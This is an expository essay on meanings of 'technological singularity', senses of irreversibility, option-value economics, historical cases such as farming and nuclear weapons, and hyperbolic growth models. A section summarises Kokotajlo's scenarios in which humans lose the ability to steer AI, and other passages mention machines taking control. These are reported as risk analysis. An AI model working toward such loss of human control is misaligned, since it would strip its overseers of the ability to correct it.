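# Types of technological singularity and whether any is a point of no return

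## How the word singularity came to be used of technology

A technological singularity is a supposed break in human history that technology would cause. Writers have used the name, or something close to it, since the 1950s, but for different kinds of break. Some mean a pace of invention that nobody can keep up with. Others mean the moment when machines start to design better machines, which then design better ones still. Economists have used the word for growth whose rate keeps climbing, and novelists for a period in the future that nobody alive can picture. Since 2025, several heads of AI companies have claimed that the singularity, in some sense, has already begun.

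What a person means by "singularity" determines what evidence is relevant to their claim. It also affects whether anyone could undo the change. Growth that speeds up can slow down again, but a mind that outwits everybody may not let anyone switch it off. Part of the confusion comes from the word itself, which has one meaning in mathematics and a related but different one in the physics of black holes.

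### The word in mathematics and physics

In mathematics, a singularity is a point where a function has no value or stops behaving smoothly. An example is the expression 1/(T − t), where t is the date and T is a fixed future date, both in years. Ten years before T it equals 0.1, one year before it equals 1, about five weeks before it equals 10, and less than four days before it equals 100. It exceeds any given number when t is close enough to T. At t = T the expression has no value, because it would require dividing by zero, though people loosely say that it "reaches infinity". After T it is negative, which makes no sense for a population or an economy, so anyone who fits such a curve to a real quantity knows in advance that the fit must fail at T or earlier.

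The expression doubles each time the remaining years halve. With ten years remaining, the first doubling takes five years, the next two and a half, and the one after that fifteen months. Infinitely many doublings fit into the ten years.

Exponential growth is slower than this, though people often confuse the two. A quantity grows exponentially when it grows at a constant percentage rate, so every doubling takes the same time. Something that doubles every two years is 32 times larger after a decade and about a million billion times larger after a century, but its value is finite on every date, so an exponential curve has no singularity.

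In general relativity, Einstein's theory of gravity, the singularity at the centre of a black hole is where quantities such as density and the curvature of space-time become infinite in the equations. The event horizon is a boundary some way out from the centre, and nothing inside it can get back out, including light. Nothing becomes infinite at the horizon, and a traveller who fell into a large enough black hole could cross it without noticing. *The Singularity Controversy* (Eden, 2016), a paper for policy makers from the Sapience Project, a London think tank, describes the singularity and the horizon separately and then uses both to explain the technological singularity. The ideas people most often borrow are that outsiders cannot see past the horizon and that insiders cannot get back across it. Both are properties of the horizon, so a writer who calls the technological singularity a point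 of no return is using the name of a different part of the black hole.

Physicists usually take an infinity in an equation as a sign that the theory no longer applies. Sandberg (2009), in *An overview of models of technological singularity*, interprets growth curves the same way. He argues that an infinite value in a model probably means that growth is about to change in kind, or that factors missing from the model are about to matter. He complains that the word "singularity" has led critics to assume that every technological singularity involves a literal infinity, and so to dismiss the subject as unphysical.

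### From Ulam's report to Kurzweil's book

Most histories start from a second-hand account of a remark by John von Neumann, one of the leading mathematicians of the twentieth century and a pioneer of computing. After von Neumann died in February 1957, his friend Stanislaw Ulam wrote a tribute for the American Mathematical Society. In *John von Neumann*, Ulam (1958) recalled a conversation about the ever accelerating progress of technology and changes in how people live, which seemed to be approaching "some essential singularity in the history of the race", after which human affairs could not continue in their familiar form. The account is a single sentence in a passage about von Neumann's talk with friends. In a letter to the physicist Robert Oppenheimer, Ulam (1957) called the first draft of the tribute hasty and uncorrected.

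Ulam was paraphrasing von Neumann, so either man may have chosen the word. "Essential singularity" is a technical term in the theory of complex functions for a point near which a function has no limit, finite or infinite, and takes practically every value. Ulam may have meant it technically or may only have liked the sound. But a page later he describes von Neumann's political forecasting as a sort of "analytic continuation", which is how mathematicians extend a function beyond the region where they first know it, and such an extension cannot pass through a singularity. The image was therefore probably mathematical and concerned the failure of extrapolation. Eden holds that the term comes from black holes rather than from mathematics. That explanation fits later writers well enough but fits Ulam badly, since he was writing a tribute to a fellow mathematician in a mathematical journal, some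 years before physicists took up the name "black hole".

Irving John Good, a British statistician, supplied the idea that now dominates the subject, though he called it an "intelligence explosion" rather than a singularity. His paper, *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), appeared in the sixth volume of *Advances in Computers*. By an "ultraintelligent machine" Good meant one that far surpasses any human being, however clever, in every intellectual activity. Designing machines is one of those activities, so he expected such a machine to design even better ones. He thought someone would probably build one before 2000, and he opened the paper by declaring that human survival depended on building one early. Good's own note, which flyingpenguin's *Good 1964* reproduces, traces the paper to talks in October 1962 and January 1963, with a first draft in April 1963 and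 a slightly amended version in May 1964. In *AI Risk & Opportunity*, a timeline of early arguments, Muehlhauser (2012) finds that Good described the same mechanism in 1959 and that Alan Turing predicted in 1951 that thinking machines would soon outstrip human powers and take control.

The usual word today is superintelligence, meaning a mind that far surpasses the best humans in practically every intellectual activity. A program that beats everyone at chess does not qualify, and neither does a machine that matches a competent engineer at everything an engineer does. In *The Singularity* (2010), the philosopher David Chalmers uses a stricter definition, reserving the term for AI at least as far beyond the most intelligent human as that human is beyond a mouse.

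Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science-fiction novelist, applied the word to Good's idea. In a 2001 interview, excerpted in the Historical Dictionary of Science Fiction's *Singularity* entry, he recalled that he first said "technological singularity" on a panel in 1982. The magazine *Omni* printed his piece of about 900 words on it in January 1983, which he calls his "first in-print fling at the Singularity" in *Miscellaneous nonfiction, and a bibliography*. In that piece, the word meant the creation of minds greater than human ones, after which the world would pass beyond human understanding. He compared this to the tangled space-time at the centre of a black hole, so he was plainly borrowing from physics.

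Ten years later he gave the idea its best-known form, in a talk at a NASA symposium on 30 and 31 March 1993. *Whole Earth Review* printed a slightly changed version that winter. Vinge (1993), in *Technological Singularity*, defines the event as a point where "our old models must be discarded and a new reality rules". The cause is again the arrival of intelligence greater than human, and he gives four ways in which it might come:

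- computers might become superhumanly intelligent in their own right;
- large computer networks, together with the people who use them, might do so as a whole;
- the links between people and computers might grow so close that the users count as superhuman;
- biologists might find ways to improve the human intellect itself.

He based the forecast on progress in hardware, which the first three routes depend on and which had improved steadily for decades. A colleague had reminded him that AI enthusiasts had already spent thirty years promising results within thirty years, so he gave specific dates. He said he would be surprised if the event came before 2005 or after 2030, a window that has about four years left.

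Vinge also discussed Ulam's sentence, and thought von Neumann had meant ordinary technical progress, not superhuman minds. For Vinge, superhuman minds were the essence of the singularity. Without them, he wrote, people would merely have a glut of technical riches that they never properly absorbed. He seems right about the sentence, which doesn't mention thinking machines. Von Neumann was working on a theory of automata and on the nervous system near the end of his life, so he and his friend Ulam may have discussed the subject, but nothing Ulam reports shows that they did.

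The inventor Ray Kurzweil brought the word to a mass readership with *The Singularity Is Near* (2005). Its first chapter, *The Six Epochs*, defines the Singularity as a future period of technical change so fast and deep that human life will be "irreversibly transformed". He has in mind a merger of people with their technology, which he dates to 2045 (*Futurist Sees Machines, Humans Merging in 2045*, Los Angeles Times). Because irreversibility is part of his definition, a change that people could reverse would not count as the Singularity in his sense, however large it was. Whether the changes he forecasts are in fact irreversible is a separate question.

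Kurzweil reads von Neumann as having observed that progress is exponential, though Ulam had written only that it was "ever accelerating", which is vaguer. If growth is exponential, it stays finite at every point in time, so there is no singularity in the mathematical sense. Kurzweil accepts this, but he uses the word because he expects growth rates so extreme that history will appear to rupture, at least to people who have not enhanced themselves.

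### Yudkowsky's three schools

By 2007 popular writing had mixed these ideas together, which annoyed Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI theorist who himself believed in the intelligence explosion. In a short essay for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's blog (2007), he separated three schools of thought. He distinguished each school's modest core claim from a strong claim that adds much more.

The core claim of the school of accelerating change is that technological change speeds up because advances in technology help produce further advances. People expect the future to bring about as much change as they have already lived through, but change is faster today than it was five centuries ago, and the recent past is a poor guide. In its strong form, the school holds that technical change follows smooth curves, typically exponential ones, so forecasters can predict with fair precision when a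 given technology, including AI, will arrive. Yudkowsky lists Kurzweil as the school's leading advocate.

Vinge represents the event horizon school, which holds that technology will soon improve on human brains, the source of all technical and social progress so far. In this view, the resulting future will be stranger than most science fiction, and different in kind, not just in its gadgets. The school's strong claim is that this future is absolutely unpredictable, because knowing what a superhuman mind would do requires being as intelligent as that mind.

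Good and Yudkowsky belong to the school of the intelligence explosion. Its core claim is that intelligence is the source of technology, so a technology that improves intelligence produces smarter minds that can go on to improve themselves again. In the strong version, this process is like a nuclear chain reaction, with each improvement setting off, on average, more than one further improvement of similar size. Progress speeds up to the pace of transistors instead of neurons, and superintelligence arrives before physical limits stop the process.

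Yudkowsky argues that the core claims support one another while the strong claims tend to contradict one another. Suppose somebody predicts what computers will be like in 2099 by extending Moore's law, the regular doubling of the number of transistors on a chip, past the arrival of smarter-than-human AI. That forecast conflicts with the strong event horizon claim, because it describes a world that such minds will have shaped, and with the strong explosion claim, because those minds would make progress depart from the old curve. Yudkowsky doesn't spell out the third conflict, which is between the strong explosion and strong event horizon claims. The claim that the feedback will run up to the limits of physics is a prediction about the world after superhuman minds appear, and the strong event horizon claim rules out such predictions. This conflict is the weakest of the three, because a person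 might foresee how fast a mind will grow without foreseeing what it will choose to do.

The three schools are more useful for classifying claims than people, because one writer can draw on all of them. Yudkowsky says that the event horizon was the original meaning of "singularity" and credits Vinge with coining the term, but the first few pages of Vinge's 1993 essay also describe runaway self-improvement by minds and steady progress in computer hardware, which are the ideas behind the other two schools.

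### Sandberg, Chalmers and Eden

Anders Sandberg, then at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, surveyed the literature more broadly and collected nine meanings of "singularity", with some of the people who used them.

| Meaning | What would happen | Names that Sandberg attaches to it |
|---|---|---|
| Accelerating change | Technology grows exponentially or faster, and the economy and society change with it | Kurzweil, John Smart |
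| Self-improving technology | Better technology speeds up the development of still better technology | Gary Flake |
| Intelligence explosion | Smarter systems improve themselves in a strong feedback loop | Good, Yudkowsky |
| Emergence of superintelligence | Smarter-than-human minds appear, by whatever process | The Singularity Institute |
| Prediction horizon | Present knowledge no longer allows anyone to foresee what comes next | Vinge |
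| Phase transition | A new form of organisation takes over, such as posthuman successors to humanity | Teilhard de Chardin, Valentin Turchin, Francis Heylighen |
| Complexity disaster | Growing interconnection raises both payoffs and instability until a crisis comes | Didier Sornette, Geoffrey West |
| Inflexion point | Growth stops speeding up and begins to slow, halfway along an S-shaped curve | Theodore Modis, the Extropian FAQ |
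| Infinite progress | Progress in some field becomes infinitely fast at a finite date | Few or none |

Some of these meanings conflict. The inflexion point is the moment when acceleration ends, which is close to the reverse of what most people mean by a singularity. Yudkowsky had rejected it because it is a bare definition, with no premises or conclusion, and he could not see what made the moment interesting. Sandberg keeps it in his list but reduces the nine meanings to three major groups: accelerating change, the prediction horizon, and an intelligence explosion that leads to superintelligence. These are nearly the same as Yudkowsky's schools, and Sandberg traces the division to the philosopher Nick Bostrom in 1998. He adds that a singularity in any of these senses might involve one small group or the whole economy, and might happen on the timescale of computers or of historical epochs.

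Chalmers distinguishes three senses of "singularity". The loose sense covers any ever-faster technical change with unpredictable consequences. The strict sense requires the speed and intelligence of machines to go to infinity. He uses the word only in a "core" sense between these two, which is Good's intelligence explosion, whether or not speed and intelligence go to infinity.

Amnon Eden instead tried to combine the meanings. An overview by Eden, Steinhart and colleagues (2012) in *Singularity Hypotheses* had described a singularity broadly, as an event or phase that will radically change human civilisation. Eden later defined it as acceleration plus discontinuity plus superintelligence, and he thinks every careful account of a singularity occurring by the middle of this century includes all three. He divides these accounts by whether machines or people become superintelligent. He calls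 machine superintelligence one of the greatest threats to human existence, while most writers who expect people to become superintelligent by amplifying their own minds are hopeful about it. The distinction matters for Vinge's four routes because only one involves machines alone, and Vinge guessed that amplifying human minds would be the easier route.

The formula of acceleration, discontinuity and superintelligence fairly describes what Vinge and his successors had in common, but it is too narrow as a definition. It excludes the founding text, since Ulam's sentence has acceleration and discontinuity but no superintelligence. Superintelligence could also arrive without acceleration. Sandberg sketches a case in which machine intelligence rises at a steady rate from a very low level, attracts little notice, and then crosses the narrow range of human ability and keeps going. Eden himself reports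 that the physicist Eric Chaisson accepts both acceleration and superintelligence but denies the discontinuity, since on a cosmic scale the next step need be no more important than earlier ones. If the three ingredients can occur separately, an argument for one is not an argument for all three, and it makes more sense to examine each on its own, as Yudkowsky did.

### The economy as a fourth type

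Neither Yudkowsky's scheme nor Sandberg's list has a separate entry for economics. Sandberg's list includes economic growth alongside technology under both accelerating change and the inflexion point. Yet a large share of the models Sandberg reviews are economic, and they describe something that none of the three schools quite covers. An economic singularity is economic growth whose rate rises without limit, or output that becomes infinite at a finite date in the model. This differs from the strong claim of accelerating change, which is typically about exponential curves, where the percentage growth rate stays constant.

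Economic growth could also speed up greatly without superintelligence. Sandberg describes a model by the economist Robin Hanson in which machines become cheap enough to replace people in skilled work. Annual growth rises at least tenfold and output doubles within months, even though the model does not assume that faster growth speeds up technical progress. The machines only need to do human work more cheaply than people do, and factories can build more of them on demand, whereas a human worker takes about twenty years to grow up. Conversely, a superintelligence could exist in one laboratory for some time before it affected world output.

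It is also practical to treat the economy separately, because its growth can be measured. Governments publish output figures every quarter, and historians have made rough estimates for the distant past, so a claim that growth is exploding can be tested against figures its advocates did not choose. The evidence on technological change in general is much less solid. Sandberg notes that counts of "paradigm shifts" suffer from cherry-picking and from people's tendency to remember recent events more readily, and one such forecast, which converges on 2053, rests on five data points.

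## What counts as a point of no return

Kurzweil made irreversibility part of his definition of the Singularity, and writers who compare the Singularity to an event horizon often imply that it is irreversible. But "irreversible" has several meanings, and they call for different evidence. A point of no return in history may be the moment after which people cannot recover an earlier state, or the moment after which they cannot recover the power to choose another course. The phrase comes from aviation, where it has the first meaning. It is the moment on a long flight when the aircraft no longer has enough fuel to return to where it took off, though the pilot can still choose between the airfields ahead. A hijacking illustrates the second meaning, because the aircraft may have enough fuel to turn back but the pilot no longer decides where it goes.

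### Five senses of "irreversible"

1. Trivial irreversibility: nobody can undo a past event.
2. Permanent loss: nobody can restore the earlier state at any price.
3. Costly reversal: people could restore the earlier state, but only at a far higher cost than they would have paid to prevent the change.
4. Loss of control: those who would choose another course no longer have the power to do so.
5. Lock-in: some feature of the future stays fixed for a very long time.

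This list includes the trivial sense because people slip into it without noticing. The legal scholar Sunstein (2008) points out in *Two Conceptions of Irreversible Environmental Harm* that time runs only one way, so any loss is irreversible if described narrowly enough. If somebody plays tennis this afternoon instead of working, those hours are gone. If a government builds a road in May, nobody can use the land for anything else that May, even if a later government digs the road up. Every past event is irreversible in this sense, so anyone who calls a singularity a point of no return has to name something that people might otherwise have got back.

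Whether a loss is permanent depends on how much of the earlier state one wants back. The OECD's *Quasi-option value*, a chapter in a manual on cost-benefit analysis, gives the example of a primary forest that farmers clear. A secondary forest may later grow on the same land and look just like the old one, though its ecology will differ. The loss is then permanent for people who wanted the original ecosystem, but not for people who only wanted a place to walk. Sunstein thinks that when environmentalists call the extinction of a species irreversible, they often mean not only that it is permanent but also that the species was unique and that no sum of money can substitute for it.

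He also doubts that there is a clear line between reversible and irreversible changes. It is often more useful to ask how hard a change would be to reverse, which can range from trivial to prohibitively difficult. Permanent loss is then the extreme end of that range. An irreversible change also isn't necessarily important or bad. Losing a wisdom tooth is permanent but matters little, and permanently ending a disease would be good.

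Loss of control is about who holds power, and it can occur while the old state of affairs is still easy to restore. A dictator's subjects may know how to run the elections they used to have. If the regime falls after thirty years, they lost control for that time, but there was no lock-in. Lock-in is the most demanding of the five because it requires that nobody changes the feature in question, including people not yet born and whoever first took power. A superintelligence might be able to enforce that, but arguing that it could requires separate premises.

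### A change that is easier to prevent than to undo

Costly reversal can sound like a matter of bad luck or poor planning, but it can also follow from the way a system works. A simple equation for tipping points shows how:

dx/dt = c + x − x³

Here x is the state of a system, for example how far a society depends on some technology, where negative values mean little dependence and positive values mean a lot. The number c is the outside pressure towards dependence, and dx/dt is the rate at which x changes. The x term pushes the system further in whichever direction it has already gone, as when people adopt a technology because others have. The −x³ term stops x from growing without limit in either direction.

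When c is 0, the system can rest at x = −1 or at x = 1. It can also balance at x = 0, but the slightest nudge moves it away. Suppose it starts in the lower state and c slowly rises. At first x rises slowly too. A resting state requires c = x³ − x, and the lower state can satisfy this only up to c = 2/(3√3), or about 0.385, where x = −1/√3, or about −0.58. When c passes 0.385, the lower resting state no longer exists, and x climbs to the upper one, near 1.15.

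Lowering c to 0.38 does not bring x back down, and neither does lowering it to 0, where x settles at 1. The upper state disappears only when c falls below about −0.385. Mathematicians call this dependence on the past hysteresis. If c had risen to 0.39, preventing the jump would have required lowering c by about 0.005, while reversing it afterwards would require lowering c by about 0.775, roughly 150 times as far. The ratio is so large only because c barely passed the threshold. If c had risen to 1, the ratio would be little more than 2.

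Sometimes nobody can push c that low. A government can stop subsidising a technology, but it may have no way to make people avoid it. If c cannot go below −0.385, the change is a permanent loss by this route, even though the equation allows a reversal at lower values of c.

The equation also distinguishes moments that people tend to confuse. The system passes the point of no return some time after c passes 0.385, because x takes time to move and moves very slowly just beyond the threshold. If somebody returns c to 0 while x is still negative, x falls back to −1. If they do it after x has passed 0, x goes to 1 and stays there. The last chance for that remedy therefore comes after c crosses the threshold but before x reaches the new state.

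This is an illustration, and real societies have many more variables. Showing that a real change is of this kind would require evidence that the system can rest in two different states under the same pressure. A steep rise is not evidence of that, because x can also rise steeply in a system with only one resting state when c is rising fast, and it will come down again when c does.

### Losing control before the machines arrive

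In *The date of AI Takeover is not the day the AI takes over* (2020), the researcher Daniel Kokotajlo defined the "point of no return" in AI as "the day we AI risk reducers lose the ability to significantly reduce AI risk". He was thinking about career plans. Someone who expects AI to take over in fifteen years might think it safe to spend ten years on training, but that plan fails if the chance to change the outcome disappears after eight.

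He separates this date from the arrival of the technology because it might come years earlier. It might come before anyone deploys an artificial general intelligence (AGI, a machine able to do the full range of human intellectual work) that surpasses people, and before world output doubles within four years. He gives three examples. In the first, a superhuman AGI is still confined to its laboratory, but nobody knows how to give it acceptable goals, other developers will soon build and release their own, and there is no time to persuade them of the danger. In the second, many weaker systems have spread through the economy, and so much money depends on them that political opposition to slowing down is too strong. In the third, AI that is good at little except persuasion has made public debate so tribal that neither governments nor AI projects will take the risk seriously.

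These cases all involve a loss of control, but some are more final than others. In the laboratory example, the obstacle is a shortage of time, and once the other developers have released their systems, a later change of mind will not help. In the other two, the obstacle is political opposition, which sometimes collapses, for instance after an accident, so these losses look hard to reverse rather than permanent. Kokotajlo's wording covers both kinds. He begins with the loss of the ability to reduce the risk significantly, but in his conclusion he also describes the date as the one on which "we" have significantly less influence over the future than before, which could still leave a group with enough influence to affect the outcome.

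The definition is also relative to a group. "We" are the people trying to reduce the risk from AI, and when they lose their influence, some company or government may have more than ever. That is reasonable for a definition meant to help those people plan their careers, but meeting it doesn't by itself show that humanity has lost control. Kokotajlo concedes that influence may decline over several years and that the decline may already have begun. If so, any single date is approximate, and two careful observers could choose dates years apart.

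### What it is worth to keep a choice open

Economists have studied irreversible choices since the 1970s. In *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, Arrow and Fisher (1974) considered a virgin redwood forest that the authorities could either preserve for recreation or open to loggers. If they preserved it, they could still allow logging later, but they could not undo logging. While the forest's value is uncertain, the value of keeping that option therefore has to count against logging. In *Investment decisions under uncertainty*, Henry (1974) analysed a ring road through public forests around Paris. He showed that a planner who replaces uncertain future values with their averages will make irreversible decisions too often, even if the planner has no particular aversion to risk.

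Suppose a new technology would bring benefits of 20 units but had an even chance of also doing 30 units of irreparable damage. Going ahead now is worth 20 − ½ × 30 = 5 on average. Doing nothing is worth 0, so a government that had to decide today would go ahead.

Now suppose the government can wait a year and will by then know whether the technology is dangerous. The delay reduces the benefit of a safe technology from 20 to 16. If the technology is safe, the government goes ahead and gains 16, and if it is dangerous, the government drops it and gains nothing. Waiting is therefore worth 8 on average, compared with 5 for going ahead immediately. Economists call the difference of 3 the quasi-option value, the gain from delaying an irreversible choice in order to learn. If the government instead had to pay 4 for research whatever it found, waiting would be worth 6, which is still better than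 going ahead immediately.

| Choice | Average value |
|---|---|
| Go ahead now, with no way to repair the damage | 5 |
| Wait, learn the truth, then decide | 8 |
| Wait, learn nothing, then go ahead | 1 |
| Go ahead now, and cancel everything at no cost if the technology proves dangerous | 10 |

The last row shows how much the decision depends on irreversibility. If the government could cancel the technology, wiping out both the damage and the benefit, it should start at once, because it would gain 20 half the time and lose nothing otherwise. If cancelling caused a loss of its own, starting at once would still beat waiting as long as that loss was below 4. Above that, the government should wait. It therefore needs to know only whether the loss from undoing the change would be above or below 4, not whether the change is irreversible in some absolute sense.

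The row with a value of 1 is a warning against delay for its own sake. According to the OECD, delay gains nothing if nothing can resolve the ignorance. Hanemann (1985) points out in *Quasi-Option Value* that the original result assumes information arrives with time whether or not anybody develops the land. That is reasonable for a forest that botanists can keep studying, but much less so for a technology whose effects appear only when people use it. For such a technology, the case for waiting becomes a case for small trials, provided the trials are reversible.

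Both acting and waiting may cause irreversible losses. Sunstein makes this point about climate policy, where emissions do lasting damage, but money spent on cutting them can't be recovered, and nuclear power brings lasting hazards of its own. The same applies to machines. If a delayed technology would have cured a disease, the people who die in the meantime are a permanent loss. Good, who tied human survival to the early construction of an ultraintelligent machine, thought waiting was the greater danger. Anyone who opposes a technology because its effects are irreversible has to compare them with the permanent losses that delay would cause.

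Later economists found limits to the theory itself. *The Irreversibility Effect Revisited* reports that the argument for keeping options open holds more widely than most economists had recognised, but can fail when people strongly prefer to keep their consumption steady from one period to the next. A more practical difficulty is that the example assumes a 50% chance of damage, and there is no record of past singularities from which to estimate that probability.

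### Farming and Greek writing

The adoption of farming is perhaps the best historical candidate for an irreversible change in how people live. People in the Middle East began to farm more than ten thousand years ago, and people in several other regions later did so independently. Some groups, however, have given up farming. The Moriori of the Chatham Islands, east of New Zealand, descended from Polynesian farmers but lived by fishing, hunting and gathering because the islands were too cold for their ancestors' crops.

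Humanity as a whole could not return to foraging. Before farming, the world probably held a few million people, and it now holds more than eight billion, far more than wild food could support. A return would require an unprecedented famine or a fall in births over many generations. Reversal would be so difficult that this amounts to permanent loss. It is also about the closest historical example of lock-in, since most people have lived on cultivated food for thousands of years, though nobody planned it and no ruler enforced it.

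It is much harder to say when the point of no return came. Early farmers did not commit their descendants to farming, since they could go back to gathering the next year if the harvest failed. Going back became impossible as populations grew beyond what the surrounding land could feed without crops, and the people living through this could hardly have noticed. Foragers whose land the farmers took lost their way of life sooner, because they still knew how to forage but no longer controlled the land they needed for it.

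In Greece after the Bronze Age, by contrast, a loss that looked permanent turned out to be temporary. Officials in the Mycenaean palaces kept accounts on clay tablets in a script now called Linear B. The palaces fell around 1200 BC, the script went out of use, and mainland Greece seems to have had no writing for roughly four centuries. By the eighth century BC, Greeks had adapted the alphabet of the Phoenicians, a trading people from what is now Lebanon.

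The Greeks lost writing for some sixteen generations, and an observer in 1000 BC would have had good grounds to call the loss permanent. They never went back to Linear B, which nobody could read until Michael Ventris deciphered it in 1952, but they did recover writing, in a better form. Linear B had depended on a small class of palace scribes, and when the palaces no longer employed them, nobody had a reason to train more. The Greeks recovered writing because their neighbours had kept it. If a change affected the whole world at once, there would be no neighbours to learn from.

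### Whether anyone can uninvent the bomb

In *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons*, the sociologists MacKenzie and Spinardi (1995) argued that if design work stopped and the designers had nobody to pass their skills on to, nuclear weapons would have been uninvented in an important but qualified sense. Anyone who wanted them again would have to go through something like the original invention. This challenges the common claim that nuclear weapons can't be uninvented, which people also make about AI.

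Their argument depends on a distinction between explicit and tacit knowledge. Physics Today's *Learning to build the bomb* quotes their definition of explicit knowledge as information that people can put into words or symbols and so can store and copy. Tacit knowledge is knowledge that nobody has put into words, and perhaps nobody can. For example, most people who ride a bicycle could not explain how they do it, and nobody learns to ride from a list of instructions. Tacit knowledge exists only in the people who have it, so it can be lost when they die.

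The early history of the bomb suggests that much of the necessary knowledge was of this kind. The physicists who came to Los Alamos, the American weapons laboratory, already understood the basic idea by the spring of 1943. The theorist Eugene Wigner had told Edward Teller not to bother joining, because he thought the rest would be easy once somebody had produced the plutonium. MacKenzie's *Knowing Machines* reports that the first plan for the laboratory provided for 18 scientists, 20 assistants and five secretaries. Less than three years later it had a technical staff of about 3,000. The founders had assumed, for instance, that the armed forces could supply a suitable gun to drive the pieces of a bomb together. No such gun existed, and the laboratory mostly had to design and test its own.

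Copying the bomb was also hard. In June 1945 the physicist Klaus Fuchs gave the Soviet Union a sketch, measurements and a detailed description of the American design. With Stalin's full backing, Soviet scientists took four years to reproduce it, slightly longer than the Americans had taken to make the original. The British, some of whom had worked on the American bomb, also took longer. In *Isn't it time we forgot about the atomic bomb?*, a newspaper article, Mackenzie and Spinardi add that the American designers they interviewed insisted that computer programs could not replace human judgement. The United States then had no more than a few dozen fully experienced designers, and the number was falling.

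The Soviet case is weaker evidence than it first appears. The country was in ruins after the war and had to build an entire industry to produce plutonium, so nobody can tell how much of the four years was spent recovering skills. The two sociologists acknowledge this and accept that people willing to take short cuts could build a crude device reasonably quickly. Short of a social catastrophe, the textbooks would survive, and so would the knowledge that a bomb is possible. The Americans lacked that knowledge in 1943, and having it would make any later attempt less of a gamble. The ability to build reliable modern weapons on demand could disappear, but that is much less than uninvention in the ordinary sense.

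More generally, a technology needs upkeep. Ritchie (2023), in *Irreversibility and Nuclear Disarmament*, lists what a state must do to remain nuclear-armed: fund programmes, train recruits, modernise factories, refurbish weapons and keep politicians' support. If it stops for long enough, the weapons programme breaks down and becomes steadily harder to rebuild. He describes a range of disarmament, from taking warheads apart while keeping the components to giving up all means of production, and even nuclear power. Each step makes rearming harder, but none rules it out, because a sufficiently determined state could probably rearm eventually. He therefore prefers to aim for adequate rather than total irreversibility, and he takes into account a state's intentions as well as its capacity.

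The same decay might also make gradual dependence on machines hard to reverse. If machines did a skilled job for so long that the last human practitioners retired, society would lose the tacit knowledge needed to do the job without machines.

### Questions to ask of each type

These cases suggest that anyone who says a singularity would be irreversible should specify in what sense, for whom, and from what moment.

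Each sense of "point of no return" requires different evidence. Showing a permanent loss requires explaining what people could not restore and why. Showing costly reversal requires at least a rough estimate of what prevention and restoration would each cost. Evidence for loss of control concerns who could still stop or redirect the process, and evidence for lock-in concerns what would keep the feature fixed after the people and machines that established it had gone. An argument for one of these doesn't establish the others. For example, farming had no moment at which some group seized control of the future, and a dictatorship may leave nothing that its successors can't undo.

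"For whom" matters because a change can be irreversible for one group but not for another. Farming was irreversible for humanity as a whole, but the ancestors of the Moriori gave it up. Writers on the singularity tend to say "we", which may mean everyone alive, the citizens of one country or the few hundred people working on a problem.

The moment when change becomes irreversible is the hardest thing to identify. People may lose the ability to turn back long before anything dramatic happens, as Kokotajlo fears, or long after, as happened with the first farmers. A forecast of when some machine will arrive is therefore a forecast of a point of no return only if it comes with an explanation of why people could change course the day before but not the day after.

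## Accelerating change and growth curves that reach infinity

Ulam wrote of "ever accelerating" progress without saying how strongly it accelerates, which decides whether a growth curve can reach infinity. One equation covers the main cases:

dx/dt = k x^(1+e)

Here x is the growing quantity, such as a population, t is time in years, and k is a positive constant that sets the pace. Dividing both sides by x gives k x^e, the growth rate as a proportion of x. The number e (not the mathematical constant 2.718...) measures how strongly this proportional rate depends on x.

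If e is 0, that rate is k at every size, so growth is exponential. If e is above 0, the rate rises as x rises, and growth is hyperbolic. When e is 1, for instance, doubling x also doubles its percentage growth rate. To find out where this leads, put everything involving x on one side, so that x^−(1+e) dx = k dt, and integrate from a starting value x0 at time 0:

x^(−e) = x0^(−e) − e k t

The right-hand side falls by the same amount every year, so it must reach zero. The left-hand side can only approach zero if x grows beyond every limit. Both therefore happen at the same date, the finite-time singularity:

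t* = 1/(e k x0^e)

When e is 0, this formula divides by zero, and the solution is instead x = x0 exp(kt), which is finite on every date. The table shows three cases with x0 = 1 and k = 0.03, so each starts out growing at 3% a year.

| Year | e = 0 | e = 0.5 | e = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.35 | 1.38 | 1.43 |
| 20 | 1.82 | 2.04 | 2.50 |
| 30 | 2.46 | 3.31 | 10 |
| 33 | 2.69 | 3.92 | 100 |
| 60 | 6.05 | 100 | no value |
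| 66 | 7.24 | 10,000 | no value |
| Infinite after | never | about 67 years | about 33 years |

After ten years the highest value is only about 6% above the lowest. With a decade of rough data, it would be hard to tell the three curves apart, even though one of them becomes infinite in another 23 years. The date of the singularity is also very sensitive to e. Any positive value produces one, but with e = 0.01 it is more than 3,300 years away.

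Some growth is faster than exponential but never becomes infinite. In *A Finite-Time Technological Singularity Model With Artificial Intelligence Self-Improvement*, Kendiukhov (2020) gives the case where a quantity's percentage growth rate rises with the logarithm of the quantity. This produces double exponential growth, in which the growth rate itself grows exponentially. Double exponential growth bends upwards on a logarithmic chart, where exponential growth is a straight line. So an upward bend, which Kendiukhov suggests can be a sign of an approaching finite-time singularity, isn't enough on its own to show that one is approaching.

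The computer scientist Toby Walsh (2016) points out in *The Singularity May Never Be Near* that whether intelligence grows exponentially depends on the scale used to measure it. Exponential growth becomes linear on a logarithmic scale. A hyperbolic curve still reaches infinity on that scale, but a claim about the shape of any curve means little until people agree on what they are measuring, which is not a problem for population because people can be counted.

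### The doomsday equation

On 4 November 1960, *Science* published the best-known attempt to fit a hyperbolic curve to history. Von Foerster, Mora and Amiot (1960) calculated in *Doomsday* that the human population would become infinite on Friday 13 November 2026 if it kept growing as it had for two thousand years. Heinz von Foerster was an Austrian-born physicist at the University of Illinois and a leader in cybernetics, the study of how systems regulate themselves. Mora and Amiot were his students.

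Biologists usually assume that crowding slows growth, because animals compete for food and predators find them more easily. The simplest version of that assumption gives the logistic curve, an S-shaped curve that levels off at a maximum. It had fitted fruit flies in milk bottles and bacteria in dishes reasonably well. Von Foerster and his students argued that people are different because communication lets them form coalitions against nature. A larger population may then overcome hazards better and therefore grow faster. In the equation above, that means e is greater than 0.

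To test the idea they collected 24 estimates of world population, from the time of Christ to 1958, and found the curve that fitted best:

N = 1.79 × 10^11 / (2026.87 − t)^0.99

N is the number of people and t is the date in years. The exponent of 0.99 corresponds to an e of about 1.01, so the percentage growth rate was almost exactly proportional to the population. The estimates typically deviated from the curve by about 7%. The fitted date had a margin of error of ±5.5 years, and its decimal part, 0.87, puts it in the middle of November. The exact day was chosen because it is a Friday the 13th and von Foerster's birthday.

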